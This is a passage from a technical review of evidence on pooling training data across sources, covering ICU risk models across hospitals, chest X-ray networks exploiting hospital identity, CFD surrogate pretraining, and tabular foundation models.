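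These figures measure the drop, not the gap, and they may be slightly too high. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that scored best on data from the same source as its training data. The best of several scores is usually partly luck, which would inflate the drop. But nobody knows how the 488 models without an outside test would have done.

Hospitals can also discover a drop in performance after they start using a model. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a proprietary sepsis score that did much worse in an independent evaluation than its users had been led to expect.

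*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) compared ELDER-ICU, a model that rates how ill elderly intensive-care patients are, with retrained versions at several centres. Retraining on local data raised AUROC by 0.066 at a South Korean site and 0.076 at a Chinese one. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested a model for children that was built on data from many hospitals. It concluded that individual hospitals should still assess the model locally and might have to redevelop it with their own data.

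A model whose error grows by a larger percentage at a new hospital can still be the more accurate one there. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* left out each of ten American hospitals in turn and trained forecasting models on the others. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, had 12.8% higher error at the hospital left out than on the standard test. The error of ARIMA, a classical statistical method, rose by 7.9%. But the LSTM's error was still about a third of ARIMA's (0.106 against 0.301), and it had risen less in absolute terms.

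### A discharge model at three Dutch hospitals

Three Dutch hospitals use Pacmed Critical to help decide whether a patient can leave intensive care. The tool estimates the risk that the patient will return or die within seven days, and each hospital has a version trained on its own records. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model could serve all three. They trained a model for each hospital, using records of 44,837 patients in total, and another model on pooled records from Maasstad and OLVG, two large teaching hospitals. They tested every model at every hospital, including the academic hospital Amsterdam UMC. The models are boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

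| Tested at | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Amsterdam UMC model | Pooled model (Maasstad and OLVG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| OLVG | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.765 | 0.711 |

Each single-hospital model scored highest at the hospital where it was trained, and none beat the local model at any other hospital. Pooling made no difference at the two hospitals that contributed data. At Amsterdam UMC, the pooled model scored 0.054 lower than the local model and 0.006 higher than the better of the two single-hospital models. The 0.006 gain is within the variation between repeats of the test. A pool of only two hospitals is a weak test of what a large pool could do.

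Most of the gap at Amsterdam UMC comes from comparisons between heart-surgery patients and other patients. The OLVG model scored 0.060 lower than the local model on all patients, but only about 0.02 lower within each group. Of the heart-surgery patients there, 2.2% returned or died, against 9.2% of the others. The local model predicted averages of 3.2% and 8.1%, while the OLVG model predicted 8.5% and 11.3%, which separates the groups less.

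That model predicted a rate of 4.7% for OLVG's own heart-surgery patients, close to the actual 4.3%, so the two hospitals probably treat these patients or record their data differently. Applying a single correction to all the model's predictions at Amsterdam UMC would not fix this, because its estimates were almost four times too high for one group and only about 1.2 times too high for the other.

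### Training on every database but the target

Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of pooling in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*. They converted intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China to a common format, including records of the drugs patients received, which earlier collections had mostly left out. They then trained models to give early warning of circulatory, respiratory and kidney failure, and of general decline.

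The table gives the average scores of a GRU, another neural network for sequences, over the four tasks (two for Zigong). The first column of scores is for training on the target database alone, the second is for one model trained on all the databases, and the third is for a model trained on all except the target.

| Target database | Local data only | All databases | All but the target |
|---|---|---|---|
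| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| eICU (about 200 American hospitals) | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.903 |
| SICdb (Austria) | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| PICdb (children, China) | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.708 |
| Zigong (suspected infections, China) | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.781 |

In the five American and European databases, a pooled model trained without local data scored only 0.01 to 0.04 lower than a local model. A hospital with no usable records would therefore lose fairly little by starting with a pooled model. But the gap was 0.08 for the Chinese children's hospital and almost 0.10 for Zigong.

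Including the target in the pool helped slightly at the three European databases and hurt slightly at the two American ones. This fits the account of bias and variance in the previous section, since the American databases are the largest and models trained on them have the least random error to remove. Zigong did not gain the most, although it is the smallest database. Its patients, who all had a suspected infection, make up less than 1% of the pool and so had little influence on the pooled model.

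Boosted trees with hand-designed summaries of each patient's history usually scored higher than the neural networks. Pooling affected both kinds of model similarly. It lowered the trees' average AUROC by about 0.01 at each American database and by 0.08 at Zigong, and raised it by 0.004 at HiRID and 0.009 at SICdb.

Burger and colleagues also trained on one outside database at a time. Across the 26 combinations of target and task, the best model trained on a single outside database and the best model trained on all of them each came out ahead about equally often. MIMIC-IV and eICU were each other's best single source on every task. For kidney failure at eICU, training on MIMIC-IV alone scored 0.837, while the best model trained on all the databases except eICU scored 0.822. At SICdb, pooled training did better than any single source on all four tasks, and the best single source was the Swiss,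 the Dutch or the American eICU data, depending on the task.

The comparison is biased towards the single source, because Burger and colleagues picked it after seeing the test scores. A hospital choosing in advance could easily pick a worse one. Pooling did about as well without using test scores to choose a source, which is a good argument for it when a hospital has no local data for comparing sources.

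The group previewed a successor, *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, in August 2025 and published the full paper in April 2026. It describes ICareFM, a network pretrained on 650,000 stays to predict when clinical events will occur. ICareFM consistently beat conventional models and earlier pretrained ones, including in transfers to hospitals outside its training data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICareFM's performance followed a square-root rule, in which four times as much outside data gave the same gain as twice as much local data. By that rule, matching the gain from ten times as many local patients would take a hundred times as much outside data.

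### What outside data is worth in local patients

Londschien and colleagues measured how much outside data adds for a hospital that already has some local data, using nine intensive-care databases with about 400,000 patients. They trained boosted trees on outside data, then trained local models on random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database, repeating each size 20 times. They defined the value of the outside data as the number of local patients a local model needs to perform as well as the model trained on outside data.

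They also tested a model that kept the structure of the outside model's trees but adjusted their predictions using local patients. The unadjusted outside model did best when there were very few local patients, the adjusted model did best when there were more, and a purely local model did best when there were more still.

For five of the six databases classed as typical adult intensive care, the outside data was as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. It stopped helping once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. At PICdb, the Chinese children's hospital, it was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting blood levels of lactate or creatinine, which are signs of poor circulation and kidney trouble. With 200 local patients, a general hospital would therefore benefit from outside data, but a children's hospital might do as well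 without it.

The higher figures are less certain because Londschien and colleagues extrapolated some curves beyond the number of patients available. The figures also depend on the method. Adjusting only the trees' predictions leaves less room to adapt than fine-tuning a whole network, so local training may overtake adjusted trees sooner. Burger and colleagues pretrained networks on all databases except HiRID, then fine-tuned them on HiRID. These networks beat ones trained from scratch with up to tens of thousands of local admissions. The fine-tuned GRU also matched or beat boosted trees trained on the same local patients.

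#### Using the differences between hospitals

Pooling normally ignores which hospital each record came from. Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression, which uses that information to look for relations that hold everywhere. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so at every hospital, for example, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on how readily doctors prescribe them. The method minimises

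sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of [number of records × (average error in that database)²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary pooling. A larger γ penalises a model whose predictions are too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if those errors cancel across the pool.

The best γ reduced squared error by about 1% at several databases and about 3% at PICdb when boosted trees predicted creatinine. These gains are small, but in some cases they doubled the number of local patients needed to match the outside model. Choosing γ in advance is difficult. The usual procedure leaves out one training database at a time and keeps the value that works best on average. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was too low for the databases that differed most from the training data, where the method could help most.

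#### Pretraining and small local samples

*PULSE-ICU* pretrained a network on 57,726 stays from a single hospital's dataset, MIMIC-IV, by hiding some events and having the network predict them. The network was then fine-tuned for clinical tasks on the same hospital's data. Without further changes, it scored an average AUROC of only about 0.65 on three outside datasets. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled data from HiRID, or roughly 300 stays, it scored 0.812 to 0.861, depending on which part of each patient's long record it used.

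Differences in how hospitals record data may explain much of the low zero-shot score. The pretraining data contained 951 kinds of event, of which the HiRID version had only 38. HiRID also recorded events far more often, averaging 3,471 per stay against 604 in the MIMIC-IV data used for fine-tuning. If much of the difference lies in the format, a few hundred examples could be enough to adapt to it. But in these tests *PULSE-ICU* uses the same large network, trained from scratch, as its local baseline, and a simpler local model might also do well with 300 stays.

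In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) pretrained a network on two pooled databases to forecast patients' later measurements, which requires no labels. They then fine-tuned it on a third database to predict death. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Random guessing would score only the death rate on this measure.

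| Target | 1,000 local samples, from scratch | 1,000 local samples, pretrained | 9,000 local samples, from scratch | 9,000 local samples, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.436 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.261 | 0.290 | 0.384 | 0.388 |
| eICU | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.316 | 0.352 |

Pretraining helped everywhere with 1,000 local samples, but with 9,000 it made almost no difference on MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so when either is the target, the pool includes data from that hospital. The gain on eICU is better evidence of transfer between hospitals, because the pool for eICU contained only the two Boston databases.

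Jagd and colleagues also tried freezing the pretrained network and training only its final layer. With 5,000 local samples, this did worse than training from scratch at MIMIC-IV and eICU.

Pretraining can help even with a handful of training examples. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) took a network pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. With four training examples, the network reached an average AUROC of 0.652, while boosted trees trained locally scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. A score of 0.652 would still be poor for most clinical uses.

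### When a second hospital makes an X-ray model worse

An average over all patients can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for such groups in four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and treated each collection as one hospital. For nine labels, they trained one network on images from a single collection and another on the same images plus images from a second. They tested both networks on held-back images from the two collections.

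Compton and colleagues split the test images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Adding images from the second hospital to the training set lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included that hospital, which should have favoured pooling. When they kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with images from the second, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

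#### Hospital identity as a clue

The proposed explanation is a spurious correlation that arises when pooled hospitals have different disease rates. In the MIMIC collection, 6.82% of images have a pneumonia label, against 1.31% in the NIH collection. An image from MIMIC is therefore about five times as likely to have the label, so a model can use the hospital an image came from to help predict pneumonia.

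The same shadow on the film then implies different risks at the two sites, as with the August and January patients earlier. If the shadow is ten times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without, a patient who has it has a 42% chance of pneumonia at MIMIC and 12% at NIH. Both estimates are right, but a 30% alarm threshold would flag this patient at MIMIC and not an identical one at NIH.

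A network that relies on this clue should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, and less accurate for healthy patients at the first and sick patients at the second. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases in which pooling did harm. They also point out that in 44 of those 47 cases, the worst-performing group was one of the two expected to lose accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 other cases.

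A network can easily find the clue. A simple linear classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of every disease network, even for hospitals the network had never trained on. It detected disease from the same features with only 70–80% accuracy. Another network, given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, identified which of the four collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Cropping out printed text at the edges would therefore not remove the clue.

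Adding a hospital's data usually did more harm if the disease was rarer there than at the first hospital. The effect also differed between diseases whose rates vary widely between hospitals. Adding data almost always helped with an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on other clues.

Worst-group accuracy is a strict measure that depends on the cut-off. For pneumonia its median was only 0.16, so these models typically got most of the worst group wrong. A separate cut-off for each hospital might recover some of the missed cases without retraining, but not if the clue had kept the network from learning to detect disease in the lungs. Ranking within each hospital does not depend on a cut-off, and by that measure Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia model differed little from the local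 ones.

#### Balancing the disease rates

If the clue exists because one hospital has more disease, an obvious remedy is to make the rates equal. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower rate. This can remove most of a collection. The NIH collection has 113,000 images, of which about 1,480 show pneumonia, so matching MIMIC's rate of 6.82% leaves only about 21,700 images, or about a fifth of the collection.

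Balancing improved on ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but the balanced pool beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded useful data. Overall, the balanced pool had lower worst-group accuracy than a single hospital in 27% of cases, compared with 43% without balancing. With the size of the training set held constant, the figures were 16% and 51%. These results are strong evidence that unequal disease rates cause much of the harm, and that the images lost to balancing account for part of what it fails to repair.

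Balancing can also fail because hospital and disease can remain linked among images that look alike, even after the overall link between them is removed. Suppose that either disease or one hospital's scanner can produce a hazy patch. Images with such a patch are then less likely to show disease if they come from that hospital, even if both hospitals have the same disease rate. This can happen when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital could be identified less reliably from the atelectasis networks' features than from the features of networks for other diseases (93% against 99%).

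### Choosing which hospitals to add

Differences between hospitals can affect a model even when the data contain no X-ray marks. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used data from patients' first day in intensive care to predict whether they would die. They took 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing from each of 12 hospitals in eICU. Adding data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

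Unlike the three hospitals in the Netherlands, some hospitals got better predictions from a model trained on another hospital's data than from one trained on their own. At hospital 73, AUROC was 0.06 higher with the model from hospital 199. Only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, so its training set contained about 28 deaths, and data from a hospital with more deaths may have provided more examples to learn from. But hospital 73's test set would contain only about eight deaths, too few to measure AUROC precisely.

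Shen and colleagues test a source hospital before training a full model on its data. They train a simple classifier to tell the source's records, including outcomes, from the target's, then average the probability it assigns to the source across the source's own records. An average near 0.5 means that the two hospitals look alike, and an average near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart. The test resembles the divergence estimate in the previous section, but its classifier is simple enough that the scores differ between hospitals and can be used to rank them.

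At hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on local data scored 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the other hospitals left it unchanged. At hospital 443, an LSTM was less sensitive to which hospitals were added, and even the three least similar helped slightly.

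The test is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals was −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Simple comparisons of age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with that change. Shen and colleagues chose the test from several candidates using the same 12 hospitals on which they then demonstrated it, so it may work less well elsewhere. It also ranks the sources without giving a score above which a hospital should stop adding them. A hospital with enough local data can decide when to stop more directly, by adding one source at a time and checking the model on held-back local patients.

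A better average also did not guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop at hospital 199 to small samples, but the gain at hospital 443 is doubtful for the same reason.

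### Few databases and many simultaneous changes

Much of this evidence comes from the same patients. Of the 84 externally validated studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. Burger, Londschien, Jagd and their colleagues all used both, as did *PULSE-ICU*. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had used different hospitals. It also provides little evidence about hospitals that lack the staff or equipment to produce a research database.

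The databases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what causes a drop in performance. Burger and colleagues noticed that kidney-failure models transferred especially well between HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and SICdb, and suggested this is because those three record data every five minutes while the others record hourly. But they are also the three European databases, so similar treatment could explain the result equally well. The Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008, but medical practice also differed between the years before and after.

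The definition of the outcome can also differ between databases. In most databases, Londschien and colleagues counted a patient as free of circulatory failure only if the patient had a normal blood pressure reading. In PICdb and Zigong, they also counted patients with no reading, because those databases had so few. A model may therefore do badly on these two databases because the patients, the records or the definition of the outcome differ.

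All the comparisons of training data above use past records, in which doctors had already acted on what they saw. If staff notice a patient's decline early and prevent organ failure, the record shows no organ failure, and a correct warning would count as a false alarm. Hospitals differ in how often this happens, and using a model daily would change the rate further. None of these studies measured whether patients did better with a pooled model than with a local one. Past records also can't show what would happen if a hospital replaced its monitors but kept the same patients, doctors and definitions.

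## Controlled tests of pooled pretraining in fluid simulation and tabular data

Simulations allow tighter control than hospital records. Researchers can make every network the same size, train each one the same amount, and compute the right answer for any test case.

Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, ran such a comparison on the flow of air or water around solid bodies. Engineers usually calculate this flow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the space around a car or an aircraft into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. CFD is slow, and the computing for one recent aircraft dataset is estimated to have cost millions of dollars. A trained network can approximate a simulation in seconds, but engineers currently have to run new simulations to train it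 for each new application. Pooling would save much of that cost if simulations of other shapes could replace most of the new ones.

The network receives the shape as a cloud of points. For aircraft, it also receives the speed relative to that of sound and the angle of attack, at which the aircraft meets the air. It then predicts the pressure and friction on the surface, and the pressure and velocity in the surrounding fluid. For each of these four quantities, the error is

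√(sum of squared differences between predicted and true values) / √(sum of squared true values)

A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting zero everywhere scores 1. The main results average the four errors.

### Ten datasets and an equal training budget

| Dataset | Shapes | Simulations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | Cars | 8,000 | Pretraining |
| DrivAerML | Cars | 500 | Pretraining |
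| WindsorML | Simplified cars with a square back | 355 | Pretraining |
| Emmi Wing | Tapered wings | 30,000 | Pretraining |
| SuperWing | Kinked wings | 28,856 | Pretraining |
| Double-Delta | Delta wings | 2,448 | Pretraining |
| AhmedML | Simplified cars | 500 | Held out |
| SHIFT-Submarine | Submarines | 100 | Held out |
| SHIFT-CCA | Uncrewed combat aircraft | 100 | Held out |
| HiLiftAeroML | A passenger plane with various flap settings | 1,800 | Held out |

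The experiment holds the training constant, but the datasets differ in more than shape because they come from different simulation programs, which treat turbulence in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues trained a single-domain model on each of the six pretraining datasets and one pooled model on all six. Every model had 32 million weights and trained for 100,000 steps, with one simulation per step. Because the pooled model's steps were split among the datasets, it trained on each about a sixth as often as that dataset's single-domain model did. It went through the DrivAerML cars about 30 times but never trained on many of the Emmi wings.

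### The drop from one shape to another

Each row of this table is a model, and each column is a dataset Zhou and colleagues tested it on, always using shapes outside the training set. The last row is a pooled model trained for six times as many steps.

| Model | DrivAerNet++ | DrivAerML | WindsorML | Emmi Wing | SuperWing | Double-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | 0.143 | 0.401 | 0.470 | 0.855 | 0.830 | 0.973 |
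| DrivAerML | 0.421 | 0.048 | 0.458 | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.966 |
| WindsorML | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.067 | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.956 |
| Emmi Wing | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.617 | 0.030 | 0.742 | 1.239 |
| SuperWing | 0.973 | 1.006 | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.047 | 1.255 |
| Double-Delta | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.587 | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.057 |
| Pooled | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Pooled, six times the steps | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.063 |

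The Emmi Wing model has an error of 0.030 on its own kind of wing and 0.809 on DrivAerNet++ cars, a drop in performance of 0.779. Its error on the cars is not much better than that of predicting zero everywhere. The gap between it and the model trained on those cars is smaller, at 0.666, because that model also has an error of 0.143 on them.

Similar shapes reduce the error when a model is applied to another dataset, but they don't eliminate the gap. The lowest error of any single-domain model on another dataset was 0.401, for the model trained on DrivAerNet++ and tested on DrivAerML. Both datasets contain variants of the same car design, yet this error is about eight times that of the model trained on DrivAerML. Models trained on one of the two large wing datasets and tested on the other had errors of 0.648 and 0.742.

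When trained for the same number of steps, the single-domain models have lower error than the pooled model on all six of their own datasets. Pooling raises the error most on DrivAerML, from 0.048 to 0.134. Much of the added error comes from training for fewer steps on each dataset. With six times the steps, the pooled model trains on each dataset about as often as the single-domain model did, and it does slightly better on Emmi Wing and SuperWing and slightly worse on three others. Its error on DrivAerML is still about 50% higher. The 8,000 similar cars from DrivAerNet++, which were simulated in a different way, may interfere with learning the 500 from DrivAerML.

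### Fine-tuning on eight simulations

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for 400 steps on a few simulations from each held-out dataset.

| Held-out dataset | Untrained network | Pooled, no fine-tuning | From scratch, 8 samples | Best single-domain model, 8 samples | Pooled, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmedML | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.11 (WindsorML) | 0.09 |
| SHIFT-Submarine | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.09 (DrivAerML) | 0.09 |
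| SHIFT-CCA | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.10 (DrivAerML) | 0.10 |
| HiLiftAeroML | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.36 (Double-Delta) | 0.33 |

With eight samples, the pooled model's error was between a quarter and a half of the error of a model trained from scratch. Most of that gain comes from pretraining on any suitable dataset, since the best single-domain model tied with the pooled one on two of the four datasets and came close on the others. Pooling helped more with only two samples, when the pooled model's error was 0.12 on AhmedML and 0.14 on the submarines, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for the best single-domain models.

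As with the hospital databases, picking the best single source required the test scores. The obvious source is not always the best one. A model pretrained on cars was the best starting point for the submarines and, narrowly, for the combat aircraft. The WindsorML model was the best starting point for AhmedML but scored 0.14 on the combat aircraft and 0.50 on the passenger plane. Pooling avoids the need to choose a single source. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two other network designs, the pooled model beat every single-domain model by 0.01 to 0.05 on all four datasets at eight samples.

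Without fine-tuning, the pooled model did worse on HiLiftAeroML than an untrained network (0.90 against 0.81). The untrained network is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because its outputs are close to zero and converting them to physical units adds back the target dataset's averages. It therefore roughly predicts the average pressure, friction and velocity everywhere. An engineer without target simulations would not have these averages.

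Zhou and colleagues also tried one fixed scaling for all datasets, which needs no target averages. With this scaling, the pooled model had a zero-shot error of 0.75 on HiLiftAeroML, compared with 0.90 for the untrained network, but 0.75 is still far too high for design work. The pooled model's zero-shot error rose on the other three datasets, for example from 0.31 to 0.50 on AhmedML. After eight samples, the choice of scaling made almost no difference.

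### How good is training from scratch?

The networks trained from scratch also had only 400 training steps, which is very few when starting from random weights. When both kinds of model were given 4,000 steps, the pooled model still needed only four to eight samples to match a network trained from scratch on 64.

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) took five kinds of network, all pretrained on DrivAerML alone, and fine-tuned them using ten simulations from each of four other vehicle datasets. They gave training from scratch a better chance by continuing it until the error on held-back target data stopped improving. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and friction. On WindsorML, one network had a pressure error of 0.244 after fine-tuning and 0.173 when trained from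 scratch.

This is stronger evidence against pretraining on a single small dataset than against pooling. On AhmedML, the best network that Nerrise and colleagues trained from scratch had a pressure error of 0.124 with ten simulations. With eight simulations, Zhou and colleagues' main design had a surface pressure error of 0.25 when trained from scratch and 0.09 when pretrained on the pool. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and measured error at different points, but it suggests that longer training would close much, though perhaps not all, of the gap between scratch and pooled pretraining.

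The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the pretraining data. Keum and Warey (2026), in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*, pretrained a network at General Motors on four vehicle families and adapted it to a fifth with 20 simulations. Updating all 61 million weights gave an R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) of 0.40. Freezing most of the network gave a value below 0, which is worse than always predicting the average. Keeping the original weights fixed and adding small trainable corrections to every layer gave 0.85. A poor result after ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the pretraining was useless.

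### More datasets and larger networks

Zhou and colleagues also pretrained on two, four and six datasets for the same number of steps. Error on the held-out datasets generally fell as the pool grew, both before and after fine-tuning. But the increase from two datasets to four added WindsorML and Double-Delta, which were the best single sources for AhmedML and HiLiftAeroML. They added the datasets in only one order, so the improvement could come from greater variety or from a closer match to the held-out datasets.

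A close match between pretraining and test data can greatly reduce error. The error on SuperWing was 0.708 after pretraining on two other datasets and 0.652 after pretraining on four, but it fell to 0.082 with a pool of six that included SuperWing itself. Larger pools can also raise the error on a dataset already in the pool. On DrivAerNet++, the error rose from 0.143 for a model trained on that dataset alone to 0.151, 0.164 and 0.174 as the pool grew. In *AOT-POT* (2026), expanding a pool from 6 to 12 equation datasets multiplied one model's average error by 1.3 to 1.6.

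Networks with 121 million weights generally did better after fine-tuning than those with 9 or 32 million. Without fine-tuning, the largest networks sometimes did worse than smaller ones on new datasets, even though they had lower error on the pretraining datasets. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. Developers therefore can't rely on pretraining error to choose between pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues mixed all the datasets from the start, so their results don't show whether an intermediate training stage on similar shapes would help.

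### When the inputs leave out a condition

Pooling is also risky when two datasets contain different answers for the same input, because a network can output only one. The simulated flow around a body, for example, depends on speed, viscosity and the simulation program's approximations as well as the body's shape, and it is rarely practical to give the network all of these.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the Double-Delta wings, which were simulated at angles of attack from 11° to 19°. A network that received the angle had an error of 0.068, while one that received only the shape had an error of 0.450. Training minimises squared error, so a network without the angle does best by predicting the average of the flows at all the angles, which can be far from the right flow at any one of them. More data of the same kind would not help. A third network received a finished simulation of another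 case at the same angle instead of the angle itself. It could infer the missing condition from this example, and its error of 0.076 was almost as low as that of the network given the angle.

Pooled hospital records can pose the same problem, unless something in them reveals the hospital. The inputs did reveal the source when Zhou and colleagues mixed similar-looking cars from DrivAerNet++ and DrivAerML. These datasets use different simulation methods, but a network without a dataset label did as well as one with a label. It probably identified the dataset from the arrangement of the points or from small differences in how the designers had varied the car. X-ray networks identify hospitals in much the same way, which causes harm when they use the hospital to predict disease. Identifying the dataset is useful for the car network because it has to reproduce the results of that dataset's simulation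 method.

Giving the full pooled model a finished simulation from the same dataset as an example didn't help either. Error rose slightly on most of the six datasets and more on Emmi Wing, from 0.043 to 0.075. Blanking out the example left the predictions unchanged, so the trained network wasn't using it.

A network can't determine which conditions apply in a new dataset just by recognising the datasets in the pool. If those conditions are the same throughout the new dataset, a few samples can be enough to learn their effect. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on two samples cut the pooled model's error by about half or more on every held-out dataset.

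### Tables that transfer to unrelated subjects

Models for tabular data, such as census returns or medical measurements, give a very different result. A tabular foundation model takes labelled and unlabelled rows from a new table and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) pretrained 88 such models from scratch, each on a single table, and tested them all on 107 other tables.

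The tables were sorted into domains such as medicine, finance and physics. Models pretrained on a table from the target's own domain did no better than models pretrained on tables from other domains. Some tables were good for pretraining and others were poor, nearly regardless of the target. A model pretrained only on images of handwritten digits, stored as a table of pixel values, predicted Californian house prices well.

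The number of columns in a table predicted how useful it was for pretraining far better than the number of rows. On 72 classification tasks, a model pretrained on 2,126 rows of heart-monitoring data with 36 columns reached an average AUC of 0.914, while one pretrained on about a million poker hands with 11 columns reached 0.777.

The likely reason is how these models train. Each step uses one column as the label and some of the others as inputs, so a table with k columns allows about k × 2^(k−1) different tasks. That is about 11,000 for 11 columns and more than a trillion for 36. When Shaheen and colleagues restricted training to five tasks from a table, the models did little better than guessing, while tens of thousands of tasks gave good results. Having many columns is not enough, however, since training on a table of film data with 1,002 columns gave an AUC of only 0.684.

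Weak tables can still be useful in a pool. Adding a weak table to a strong one did no harm in two tests. In a pool of 1,732 tables, keeping only the 607 with at least 30 columns lowered the average R² on regression tasks from 0.815 to 0.789. Shaheen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of varied tasks.

### Why similarity matters for airflow but not for tables

Without fine-tuning, an airflow network has to predict the flow around a submarine from what it learned about other shapes. A tabular model, by contrast, always receives labelled examples from the target table, so it only needs to have learned a general method for using them.

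Shaheen and colleagues argue that this method consists of finding labelled rows similar to the new one and combining their labels. They gave each of the 88 models some labelled rows and then the same rows without labels. The models that best recovered the labels also tended to do best on new rows, with a correlation of 0.89. A second experiment supports the idea that retrieval causes the good predictions, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. Forcing the networks to compare rows by a simple measure of distance raised AUC by about 0.11 on average for networks pretrained on three poor tables and barely changed it for those pretrained on three good ones.

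If labelled target examples explain the difference, similarity should also matter less for airflow after fine-tuning. The results on AhmedML partly support this. Fine-tuning on eight samples reduced the WindsorML model's error from 0.38 to 0.11 and the SuperWing model's from 0.82 to 0.19. The absolute gap between them shrank from 0.44 to 0.08, but the SuperWing model's error was still over 70% higher.

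"Domain" also means different things in the two fields. The airflow datasets all have the same kinds of input and output and follow the same laws of fluid motion, whereas two medical tables may have no columns in common. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) describes tests that skip some of a model's layers and replace them with a map fitted on another dataset. The maps transferred well between the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and eICU, but less well between heart and diabetes tables with different columns. With half the layers skipped, a map from the same domain worked no better than one from another domain. With only one layer kept, a same-domain map cut the loss in AUROC from 0.093 to 0.043, while a map from another domain barely helped. Similarity between datasets can therefore matter for tables too, but a shared subject is a poor measure of that similarity.

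Pretraining on related equations can also make a physics model less accurate. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) trained networks to predict how a one-dimensional quantity changes over time under the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid motion. With 16 simulated runs, a network trained from scratch had an error of 0.094, while one pretrained on four related equations had an error of 0.186. Pretraining on an arbitrary smooth function with no physical meaning gave 0.088, about the same as no pretraining. Tripling the length of fine-tuning did not reduce the harm from pretraining on the related equations.

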